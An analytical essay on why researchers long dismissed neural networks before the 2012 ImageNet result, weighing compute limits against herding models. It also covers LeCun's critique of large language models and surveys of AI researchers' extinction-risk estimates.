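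Malik remembers that everyone was impressed, but that people disagreed about how much the result proved. The network could name the main object in a picture, but some asked whether it could also find several objects and mark where they were. They also asked whether other groups could repeat the success, and what guaranteed that training would not stop at a poor local minimum. These questions were reasonable, because even a very good contest result showed only that one group had succeeded at one task.

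Malik helped answer the question about finding objects. In late 2013 he and his Berkeley colleagues Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell took a network of Krizhevsky's design, trained it on ImageNet and adapted it to examine thousands of regions in each picture. On PASCAL, the standard test for locating objects, their system scored more than 30% higher than the best previous one. Their results also showed that features learned from ImageNet were useful for other tasks, including some with far fewer labelled pictures.

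### How fast the field changed

The ImageNet contest switched almost completely to neural networks in a year. In 2012 Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the organisers reported that the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks. Every later winner in the table also used them.

| Year | Winning method | Top-five error |
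|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Convolutional networks | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks | 11.2% |
| 2014 | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Convolutional networks | 3.6% |

Contest entries probably overstate how fast the whole field changed, because people who still preferred the older methods had little reason to enter a contest they expected to lose.

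Some of the best-known sceptics changed their minds quickly. Hinton told Mitchell that Malik and Andrew Zisserman, who led a vision group at Oxford, looked at the results and admitted he had been right, which he thinks seldom happens in science. By December 2013 Zisserman's group was publishing research on convolutional networks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used backpropagation to measure how much each pixel of an image affected the network's answer. The resulting maps showed roughly where the network had detected the object, so learned systems could offer some insight after all.

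The Oxford group also compared the old and new methods under the same conditions in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), by Ken Chatfield, Karen Simonyan and colleagues. Convolutional networks did better, but training on altered copies of the images, a technique closely associated with the networks, also improved the older methods. Chatfield had led a similar comparison of hand-designed methods three years earlier. By Hinton's account, the Oxford group was building better networks than his own after about a year.

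Companies moved even faster. Before the end of 2012, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely to sell it, and auctioned it at a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. When the bidding reached $44 million, Hinton stopped it and chose Google, because he had enjoyed working there that summer. Facebook set up a small deep learning group in 2013 and at the end of that year recruited LeCun to create a research laboratory. This hiring is weaker evidence of opinion among vision researchers, since the companies had already seen neural networks succeed at speech recognition. A company might also pay $44 million for a method that it thought had only a modest chance of transforming its business.

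Academic conferences changed more slowly. LeCun exaggerated on both counts when he told Mitchell that in 2012 you couldn't get a paper into CVPR if you used neural networks, and that by 2014 you couldn't get one in if you didn't. CVPR 2012 published a paper on convolutional networks by Schmidhuber's group, which had already won smaller image-recognition contests. Another major vision conference, ICCV, had accepted one from LeCun's group in 2009. In 2014 CVPR accepted about 540 papers, and only a small minority had "deep", "neural" or "convolutional" in their titles. Some relevant papers, including the one by Malik and his colleagues, had none of these words in their titles, but most of the work at the conference still used other methods.

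Part of the delay came from the conference calendar. Researchers submit papers to CVPR in November for a meeting the following June, so they had only about a month between the Florence workshop and the deadline for 2013. The 2014 meeting was the first to reflect a full year of work after the ImageNet result. In 2015, LeCun gave one of the main talks, "What's Wrong with Deep Learning?" By then, researchers proposing new recognition methods found it hard to get a paper accepted unless they had at least compared their method with a convolutional network.

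## Whether neural networks could have worked earlier

Dismissing neural networks did little harm if they could not have worked at the time anyway. In a 2012 online course, Hinton said that in the 1990s computers were thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, for backpropagation to work well. He added that researchers had started their deep networks with weights that were too small, a problem that better hardware would not have fixed. His explanation partly excuses the sceptics, but it also suits Hinton, because it implies that the method itself was not at fault.

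### Speed and data in 1989 and 2012

Two well-documented networks provide a check on Hinton's figures. The first is a convolutional network that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained on digits from US zip codes and printed fonts, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. It had 98,442 connections, and each connection needed about six arithmetic operations per training image: two to run the network forwards, two to pass the error back and two to work out the weight change. The second is the Toronto group's ImageNet winner of 2012.

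| | Digit network, 1989 | ImageNet network, 2012 | Ratio (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 9,840 | 1.2 million | 120 |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | 150,528 | 590 |
| Learned weights | 2,578 | 60 million | 23,000 |
| Passes through the images | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| Operations to train | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 2 |
| Operations per second | 670,000 | 1 × 10¹² | 1.4 million |

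At the speed of the 1989 workstation, the ImageNet network would have taken about 22,000 years to train.

Hinton was talking about the late 1990s, when computers were faster. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the computing used to train notable systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly in line with the improvement in chips. At that rate, a machine of 1998 would have been about 35 times faster than one of 1989, but still about 40,000 times too slow for ImageNet. Hinton's "thousands" is therefore an understatement for that task, though it might fit an easier one.

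The figure of "hundreds" is about right for the data. Fei-Fei Li's earlier collection of object photographs, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images, according to Understanding AI, so the ImageNet contest provided about 130 times as many. The MNIST collection of digits was a twentieth the size of the contest's, but its images were tiny.

### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much better the 1989 network could have been with modern methods. He rebuilt an earlier version of it, which had 9,760 weights and had taken three days to train. His laptop trained the copy in about 90 seconds. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same numbers of them, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The copy's error rate was 4.1%, close enough to the original's 5.0%.

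He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

| Change | Test digits wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 4.1% |
| A modern measure of error for choosing among ten digits | 87 | 4.4% |
| A newer rule for setting the size of weight changes | 72 | 3.6% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 | 1.6% |
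| About seven times as many training digits | 24 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, but they required 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have meant about ten days of training in 1989. The finished network would have read digits just as fast as before. More data also cut the unimproved network's errors from 82 to 54. Once the better methods were in place, the extra data removed only eight more errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Karpathy was running out of easy improvements by then, and thought that further progress would need a larger network and so a faster computer.

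A researcher in 1989 would have found it much harder to make these gains. Karpathy knew from three decades of other people's work which changes to try. He judged them all on the same test digits, which makes the final figure look slightly better than it should. Wrong guesses also delayed him less, because his laptop could have completed nearly 3,000 training runs in the three days that one took in 1989. Slow computers limited how quickly people could learn to use networks, as well as how large the networks could be.

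### The missing technical pieces

Backpropagation was the most important piece missing in the 1960s. Control theorists already had the mathematics, and Liu is puzzled that nobody working on neural networks discovered the method then. He guesses at four reasons, from most to least likely: bad luck, the belief that real neurons are all-or-nothing, a habit of treating learning as the construction of logical functions, and distrust of any method that improves weights by small steps. Only the last has much to do with hardware, because experiments that were easier to run might have removed the distrust. Rosenblatt's book covered units with continuous outputs, but as far as Liu can tell, Rosenblatt never trained even a single-layer network by following the slope of the error, as Widrow did.

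The right size for the starting weights can be worked out by hand with simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs of about size 1, and its weights are random, half of them negative. The inputs partly cancel out, so the unit's total is typically the size of one weight times the square root of 100, which is 10. With weights of about 0.01, the total is about 0.1. If every layer shrinks the signal tenfold like this, only a hundred-thousandth of it is left after five layers. Weights of about 0.1 keep the signal at full size. The 1989 digit network already scaled its starting weights to the number of inputs each unit received. The second edition of the textbook *Pattern Classification*, published in 2000, had a section on the subject, along with others on scaling the inputs and creating extra training data. But many people who tried neural networks did not know these techniques.

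Rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, are simpler than the smooth units they replaced and take less calculation. Inventing them did not require a fast computer. But Karpathy found that switching to them made little difference by itself in his small network, while *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports using them to speed up training in a much larger one. An experimenter in 1990, limited to small networks by the computers of the time, might have tried the better unit, seen no benefit and gone back to the old one.

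Normalisation means rescaling numbers so that they stay within a standard range. In 1989, Le Cun's group scaled the brightness of each digit image to run from −1 to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales the totals inside the network during training, dates from 2015. It made very deep networks easier to train, but the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 did not use it.

So none of these pieces needed modern hardware to invent. Some needed it before anyone could see that they mattered.

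### A backgammon program in 1970

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon, in the early 1990s by having it play against itself. In an online discussion, Liu estimated that training it took about 2 × 10¹³ operations and argued that this would have been feasible in 1970 if people had known about backpropagation.

Published figures support the estimate of the number of operations. Tesauro reports in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that the best early version of the network had over 25,000 weights and played over 300,000 games, and that a game between decent players lasts 50 to 60 moves. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) adds that each roll of the dice allows about 20 legal moves, and the network scores each one.

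1. Scoring one position takes two operations per weight, or 50,000.
2. Scoring 20 positions takes 1 million. Learning from the chosen move adds perhaps 200,000.
3. At 55 moves a game, 300,000 games contain 16.5 million moves.
4. The total is 16.5 million × 1.2 million, or about 2 × 10¹³ operations.

Tesauro's IBM workstation took more than a month, which implies a speed of nearly 8 million operations per second, plausible for a workstation in 1991.

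Liu's argument goes wrong on the price of computing. He assumed that in 1970 one dollar bought a million operations per second, so that $10,000 of hardware could train the network in about a day. But at that price, $10,000 would have bought 10 billion operations per second and trained the network in about half an hour, so his figures are inconsistent. Such hardware would also have been about a thousand times faster than any computer in existence at the time.

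The fastest computer of 1970, the Control Data 7600, cost about $5 million and ran about 10 million operations per second on carefully written programs. That is $500,000 per million operations per second, so Liu's price was too low by a factor of about half a million. Training TD-Gammon on a $10,000 share of the machine would have taken 32 years.

The whole machine would have needed 23 days for a single training run. If its price were spread over five years of continuous use, those 23 days would cost about $63,000, excluding staff and electricity. That is more than the $40,000 or $50,000 that the Navy could offer in the 1960s. Later versions of TD-Gammon kept improving for about 1.5 million games, according to the encyclopaedia article *TD-Gammon*. That many games would have taken the machine nearly four months.

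Special hardware might have been cheaper. Someone in the same online discussion suggested that the Stanford Research Institute could have extended Minos, which stored its weights in magnetic cores. If 10,000 weights could all change 10,000 times a second, the machine would have performed 100 million operations per second and finished in a couple of days. But this estimate is for the parts, and even with a much simpler learning rule, the Minos group had trouble telling whether faults lay in its method or its equipment.

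TD-Gammon was possible in 1970, but only for someone with weeks of time on one of the world's most expensive computers and a good reason to expect success, which nobody had. Tesauro himself thought that training a network on whole games by self-play was naive, and he expected only a baseline from it. He also relied on a learning method that Richard Sutton published in 1988. Self-play was much older. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned that way by 1959, though it used features that people had designed.

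A successful run would have impressed people but might not have changed their minds about neural networks. Hans Berliner's hand-written backgammon program BKG won a short match against the world champion in 1979. The former champion Bill Robertie estimated that against top players BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game, and that the first version of TD-Gammon would have lost 0.2 to 0.25.

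The 1989 digit network is better evidence that neural networks could have worked earlier. It would have trained in about five hours on a computer that performed 10 million operations per second, and in three weeks on one a hundred times slower. Papert was broadly right that laboratories could have run the 1980s demonstrations in 1970, though "with ease" was an exaggeration.

### The hardware lottery

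Under what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, a good idea can look like a failure because it does not suit the machines of its day. Companies built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for their development. Hooker regards the arrival of graphics processors as a fluke because the video game market funded them.

In late 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics processors for work other than graphics. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Its use for neural networks was accidental and almost didn't happen. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen 70%, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Hinton recommended Nvidia's cards to a thousand researchers and then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

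One reply to Hooker is that the neglect of neural networks itself delayed the hardware and data they needed. The figures from Sevilla and colleagues partly support this. After about 2010, the computing used to train notable systems doubled about every six months instead of every 21. Over ten years, that means growing a million times rather than about 50 times. This happened because researchers moved to more suitable chips and companies spent far more, now that they believed in the method, not because chips suddenly began to improve that fast. Chipmakers followed the demand. Computer Architecture Today, a blog about computer design, notes that modern chips are exceptionally good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which deep networks depend on.

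More enthusiasm for neural networks in 1995 would not necessarily have produced suitable graphics chips by 2000. Millions of people who played games paid for the development of those chips, which a few thousand academics could not have done. The ImageNet network ran on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each, a price that depended on sales to gamers.

The reply is stronger for data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. People had collected data decades earlier when a customer wanted results, as DARPA did with speech and the Postal Service with zip codes. But the Postal Service asked the Bell Labs group not to share its digits, so other laboratories had to cut images of whole zip codes into digits themselves, often by hand. Sharing data more widely would have cost little, but a million labelled photographs would have been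 extremely expensive before web search supplied the pictures and Mechanical Turk supplied the workers to label them.

### The 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s

Neural networks in the 1970s could not have done anything like what they did in 2012, even if researchers had thought better of them. They could have read digits if someone had trained them with backpropagation on a well-funded laboratory's computer. When Werbos brought the method to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, a test on a small problem would have been practical. The field probably lost about ten years of modest but useful results.

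Hinton's diagnosis fits the 1990s best. Understanding AI reports that convolutional networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and the computers of the time were too slow to solve the problem with much bigger networks. Hinton also granted that it made sense to try a support vector machine on noisy data with fairly simple structure. But Karpathy's re-run suggests that a larger community could have made small networks considerably more accurate through methods such as dropout that needed no new machines. A reader of Understanding AI argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the ingredients of 2012 did not work until someone combined them. That is true for photographs but not for cheques, which convolutional networks were already reading without graphics processors or ImageNet.

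By the mid-2000s the obstacles were much smaller. According to Understanding AI, graphics processors trained the ImageNet network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have. If they were 200 times faster, the six days of training would have taken more than three years on one ordinary processor of 2012. By 2019, better methods needed 44 times less computing to reach the same accuracy, which would cut the three years to about four weeks. A 2005 processor was perhaps 15 times slower, so with those methods it would have needed about 14 months. Twenty of them, sharing the work perfectly, would have needed about three weeks.

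This calculation assumes that researchers in 2005 had methods that others found only by running many experiments on graphics processors. They also had no ImageNet until 2009. Still, vision researchers who believed in neural networks could have started collecting pictures when Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, and could have used CUDA from its release. The graphics cards that Krizhevsky used went on sale in late 2010, nearly two years before his result. The dismissal of neural networks probably delayed the breakthrough in vision by one to five years.

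## Was the dismissal herding?

Two economic models help distinguish herding from agreement based on shared evidence. In one, people can see what others decide but not why. In the other, they worry about their reputations.

### A cascade in numbers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence those people had.

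Suppose researchers are deciding whether to work on neural networks. The approach is either good or bad, and at the start the two are equally likely. Each researcher runs an experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first researcher's experiment fails, so this researcher rejects the approach.
2. The second researcher can infer that the first experiment failed. If the second experiment also fails, the second researcher rejects. If it succeeds, the two results cancel out and the coin decides. Suppose the second researcher rejects too.
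3. The third researcher sees two rejections. If the approach is good, the chance of this is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. If it is bad, the chance is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. The chance that the approach is good has therefore fallen to 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.
4. If the third researcher's own experiment succeeds, the chance rises only to 43%. The third researcher rejects anyway.
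5. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have rejected whatever the experiment showed, so the third rejection adds no information. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also rejects, and so does everyone afterwards.

A hundred rejections would then contain no more evidence than the first two. A cascade in favour of the approach can start in the same way. There is about a 96% chance that a cascade in one direction or the other has started by the time four researchers have decided.

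About a quarter of these cascades are wrong. Researchers who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others barely helps. If they could see one another's experiments and followed the majority result, they would be wrong 8% of the time with 11 experiments and less than 0.1% of the time with 101.

A respected expert can make matters worse. If the first researcher's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second researcher should always defer to the first, and so should everyone after. The whole field then relies on one experiment and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when everyone's evidence is equally reliable. In a later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the high court of ancient Israel voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

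An overconfident researcher can help others in the field. If the second researcher trusts their own experiment too much to toss a coin when it conflicts with the first, later researchers learn what both experiments showed, and the share of correct outcomes rises from 75% to about 81%. Hinton, who kept asking for another six months, helped others in this way, and would have helped them just as much if his networks had failed.

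### How well research fits the model

Publishing evidence ought to prevent cascades, but researchers seldom publish their failures in detail. Minsky and Papert reported that perceptrons had disappointed about a hundred groups, but named few of them. Outsiders could see that LeCun moved to image compression in 1996, but not that his networks were still working well. Bikhchandani and colleagues give scientific theories as an example of a cascade. Few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so most accept other people's decisions, and a theory's success depends partly on the reputation of its first supporters.

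They looked for examples of behaviour that varied from place to place for no good reason, changed easily, and led some people to ignore their own information. One example is the removal of children's tonsils, which surgeons in New England did six times as often as surgeons in Sweden around 1970.

Opinion on neural networks also varied by place, as Hinton found in Edinburgh and San Diego. But the variation was less arbitrary, because the two groups wanted different things from a network.

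The dismissal was harder to reverse than the cascade in the example above. Suppose that after a thousand researchers have rejected the approach, somebody publishes one successful experiment, no more reliable than anyone else's. The next researcher then puts the chance that the approach is good at 43%. A success in their own private experiment would raise this to 64% and a failure would lower it to 25%, so they follow their own result and the cascade ends. Neural networks had several public successes of this size in computer vision before 2012, including a win in a traffic-sign contest, but most of the field did not change its view. LeCun told Mitchell that communities dismiss evidence until it is "incontrovertible" and then change all at once.

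That stubbornness has three possible explanations. Vision researchers may have had more evidence against neural networks than people in a cascade would have. They may not have noticed the successes, since many of them had never heard of convolutional networks. Or they may have had something to lose by dissenting. The sudden change after the ImageNet contest does not show whether the dismissal was herding, because a lead of nearly 11 percentage points should also persuade people who had weighed the evidence for themselves.

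The cascade model was designed to explain why people follow others even when their own evidence points the other way. People who ignored their own favourable evidence about neural networks are the hardest part of the model to find in this history. LeCun partly fits, since opinion in the field influenced his move away from networks that worked. Most people who repeated that neural networks were hopeless were still herding, because they deferred to others, but they had never trained a network and had no evidence of their own to ignore.

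### When dissent is costly

In the other model, people may know that the majority is probably wrong and still go along with it. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein studied managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is wasteful, but it can be rational for managers who want to be seen as good at their jobs.

The reasoning applies to researchers too. Suppose half of them are able and have evidence that is right 90% of the time, while the rest have evidence that is right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the researchers themselves, knows who is able. Once the truth comes out, other people will think a researcher who judged correctly has a 64% chance of being able, and one who judged wrongly a 17% chance.

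Suppose the approach has a 45% chance of being good. The first researcher's experiment fails and the second's succeeds, so the results cancel out and the chance is still 45%. The second researcher rejects the approach, since doing so will probably look better. If success would be worth ten times what the research costs, a funder would want to continue it, but the funder never hears about the successful experiment.

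Scharfstein and Stein thought reputational herding could happen only if able people tend to make the same mistakes, so that disagreeing with a colleague is itself a sign of low ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this condition is needed only when the starting odds are exactly balanced, as Scharfstein and Stein had assumed.

A little new evidence can overturn a cascade as easily after a thousand decisions as after two. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on punishing dissenters gets stronger as more people join, because more people can do the punishing. A field that resists modest contrary evidence for years looks more like this second kind of herding.

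Some of the people who persisted with neural networks were protected. Hinton thought he had kept his place at Edinburgh because of his father's standing, and CIFAR later paid for research that reviewers disliked. But it is hard to measure how many others kept quiet, because people leave few records of opinions they don't voice. Widrow kept his objections to *Perceptrons* to himself, but he had moved on to antennas and had little to fear.

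### The cases compared

The table applies both models to the main episodes. "Cost of dissent" means what a researcher risked by continuing to work on neural networks or defending them.

| Case | Grounds given | Who had tested them | Cost of dissent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute, 1960s | They could not train more than one layer well | Both groups, for years | Moderate: ARPA's money went to symbolic AI | Common evidence |
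| Funders, 1960s | Limited pay-off, weak electronics, falling interest | Mainly the researchers they funded | Unclear | Constraint, with some herding |
| Minsky's reply to Werbos, about 1970 | Backpropagation would be slow and get stuck | No known test on a network | High for a student | An expert's guess |
| AI students at Edinburgh, 1970s | *Perceptrons* had proved the approach hopeless | Almost nobody | High: ridicule and few jobs | Herding |
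| Speech recognition, 1990s | The standard method did as well or better | Speech groups, on the same tasks | Low | Common evidence |
| Support vector machines, from the mid-1990s | Good results, a single optimum, supporting theory | Bell Labs and others | Moderate: papers were reportedly harder to publish | Mostly common evidence |
| Fear of poor local minima, 1990s and 2000s | Worst-case theorems and intuition | Few sceptics; people who trained networks seldom saw the problem | Moderate | Herding |
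| Computer vision, up to 2012 | Hand-designed features won the main tests | Few vision researchers | High: rejected papers | Common evidence at first, more herding by the end |

The answer is least certain for computer vision. Neural networks had not won the tests that vision researchers cared about most, but LeCun's account of how his scene-labelling paper was reviewed suggests that the reviewers judged the method by its reputation.

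### Two literatures

A cascade requires people to see others' decisions without the evidence behind them. This is more likely when two groups rarely read each other's work. Citations give some idea of how separate the groups were.

Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". The map links two authors if the same publications often cite both. A clustering algorithm, which searches for groups with many internal links and few links to each other, split the map into two cohesive clusters. This fits their account of AI as a contest between a symbolic camp and a connectionist one.

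The map is weaker evidence of hostility than it might appear. Someone writing about theorem proving has little reason to cite a paper on training networks, so authors working on different problems will form separate clusters even if they get on well. The map also combines publications from every period up to early 2018, so it cannot show how far apart the camps were in 1975 or 2000. It leaves out the many neural network papers that never use the term "artificial intelligence".

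Even so, a symbolic researcher who read only the symbolic literature would seldom have come across neural network results, and would have known that work mainly by reputation. This helps explain how a false summary of *Perceptrons* could circulate for years uncorrected.

Separation had advantages too. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that society may learn more if separate groups reach their own conclusions and compare them later. In the 1970s and 1980s, work on neural networks continued in Japan, in psychology departments and in engineering schools, where the opinions of AI researchers mattered less. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that a person with links to two groups can break a cascade in one of them. Li Deng of Microsoft had such links, to speech recognition researchers and to Hinton's group.

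### The argument that it was herding

People wrongly believed that *Perceptrons* contained a proof about multilayer networks, and they are unlikely to have made this mistake independently. Readers who had worked through the book might have disagreed about how promising such networks were, but they would not all have come away believing in a proof that isn't there. The error had reached Edinburgh by about 1972, and a US government study was still repeating a version of it in the late 1980s.

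The belief about local minima also suggests herding. Few of the people who repeated it had tried to test it, and published reports to the contrary from people who did train networks made little difference. The belief lasted because it sounded plausible and respected people held it.

LeCun and his colleagues also renamed their subject "deep learning", partly to escape mockery. This shows that they expected prejudice from reviewers, which doesn't prove it existed. Still, they had years of experience with these reviewers, and researchers do not lightly give up a name they have used for 20 years.

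On this reading, only a handful of people judged neural networks for themselves. Thousands of others accepted their conclusions, often in a garbled form, and the size of the majority made the case against neural networks look far stronger than it was.

### The argument that it was evidence

The researchers with the most experience of neural networks also gave up on them, or came close. Widrow abandoned layered networks, and Hinton set backpropagation aside for about two years and was later reluctant to work on ImageNet. They underrated neural networks despite having every reason to overrate them, so an ordinary researcher could easily have done the same without copying anyone.

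Researchers who chose rivals to neural networks, such as symbolic programs like Winograd's, Gaussian mixtures for speech, or support vector machines, were choosing what had worked best so far. Computers in the 1990s were also far too slow to train the network that changed people's minds in 2012.

Researchers who agree because of evidence can still be overconfident. If three laboratories run independent experiments of the kind described above and all three fail, the chance that the approach is good drops from 50% to about 7%. If all three fail for a single shared reason, the chance drops only to 30%, the same as after one failure. The laboratories of the 1960s did share a reason, their all-or-nothing units, so their failures were closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

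This argument explains well why most researchers worked on other things. It is much weaker at explaining why they laughed at a student in Edinburgh, rejected papers because nobody wanted to hear about neural networks, or told people that a theorem had settled the question. Someone who prefers support vector machines because of the evidence has no need to scoff at neural networks. Newell thought neural networks were probably nonsense but still wanted one person in his department to work on them, as a sceptic relying on evidence should.

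Evidence and limited computing power explain most of researchers' choices about their own work. Herding explains much of the certainty and scorn, and why some objections lasted as long as they did after people had found evidence against them. Most of the harm came from the scorn. The field could have kept most of its effort on the methods that worked best and still funded more groups like LeCun's.

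### The rush into deep learning after 2012

Researchers have also followed one another towards neural networks. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* quotes Smolensky, who wrote in 1988 that connectionism had grown from "an obscure cult" into a movement whose meetings resembled "pep rallies". The shift after 2012 was much larger, and researchers had better reasons for it.

In machine translation, each step toward neural networks followed a result that competitors could check on their own data. LeCun told Mitchell that Sutskever, by then at Google, trained a very large network that translated about as well as the established systems. A few months later, Bengio and two colleagues got very good results from much smaller networks by adding attention, a mechanism that identifies which words of the original matter most for the next word of the translation. A group at Stanford used the design to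 win a translation contest, and within months all the large companies had switched.

It also became much easier to check whether neural networks worked. Researchers no longer have to program backpropagation by hand, because free software such as PyTorch does this automatically for almost any program. A sceptic could easily test the method on a given problem, and a great many did. This is close to the version of the cascade model in which people see one another's experiments and usually reach the right answer.

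But shared software also gives people a reason to use the same method whether or not it is the best one. A researcher who uses the popular method can borrow code, buy chips designed for it and hire people who already know it. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of conformity. Like punishment, it gets stronger as more people join, and it can drive out a better technology, for which their example is the Betamax video recorder. The hardware lottery once put neural networks at a disadvantage, but it now favours them.

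LeCun thinks the field has gone too far again, this time with large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word. He told Mitchell that they are "sucking the air out of the room" and compared communities to networks stuck in very deep local minima. In January 2026 the *New York Times* ran an interview with him under a headline about a tech "herd" marching into a dead end. According to an excerpt in *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), he expects the industry to get stuck after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

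LeCun's objection is technical. He told Mitchell that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with millions of hours of recorded driving still cannot match this. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts how an action would change the world. Such a system could try out actions in its model and choose those that lead to its goal. The model would predict only what matters, such as where other cars will go, and ignore details such as how every leaf on the roadside trees will move. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build such systems at his own company, AMI.

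There is a good case that he is describing herding. Scharfstein and Stein's model is about managers and investments, so it fits technology companies better than universities. An executive whose bet on language models fails will look less foolish than one whose unusual bet fails, because everyone else made the same bet. Olson (2025), in the newspaper column *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, describes Meta as desperate to catch up with the herd. Many laboratories have tested language models on a huge scale, but nobody has tested world models with comparable resources. A similar imbalance existed between symbolic AI and neural networks in 1970.

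The case against herding is that language models keep producing results. LeCun accepts some of this. In October 2026 he said that language models do very well at tasks such as programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Companies that invest in a method that is improving quickly at valuable work are responding to evidence, whatever their competitors do. In November he argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). Even if he is right, that would not show that the industry is heading for a dead end, because many leading models also learn from images.

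LeCun is in a different position from the neural network researchers of the 1990s. He says he worked on world models for about ten years at New York University and Meta, so Meta paid for the alternative while others were building language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the room was full when he told an audience there in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI. Dissent may be much riskier for a doctoral student. LeCun has a company that will benefit if he is right, and his success with convolutional networks is only modest evidence that he is right about language models, which is a different question.

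The rush to deep learning after 2012 was therefore mostly a response to evidence, but the later concentration on language models probably involves more herding. It may still be right, since even in the cascade model the crowd is right three times out of four. The risk is that if it is wrong, nobody will find out. Newell's policy of keeping one person on the unpopular approach was a cheap way to guard against that, but testing a world model at full scale would now cost far more than one salary.

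## What the episode says about machine-learning opinion on AI risk

Machine-learning researchers disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The typical respondent in the largest surveys puts the chance at about 5%, which is low but not very reassuring.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent also got a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

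| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents' estimates varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the plain question about extinction or disempowerment. That is more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

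The answers are rough estimates. Extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

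Critics have suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to answer the survey. Grace responds in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. About 15% of the people her team contacted took part, the invitation did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents so that indifferent people would answer too. Her best evidence is that the median was still 5% among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

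That largely answers the charge that campaigners produced the survey's result, but it also means that many answers came from people without a considered view. One option was "I can't remember thinking about this." The Edinburgh students who dismissed neural networks had at least heard an argument, even if they got it wrong.

### Surveys since 2023

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or roughly equalled the risks.

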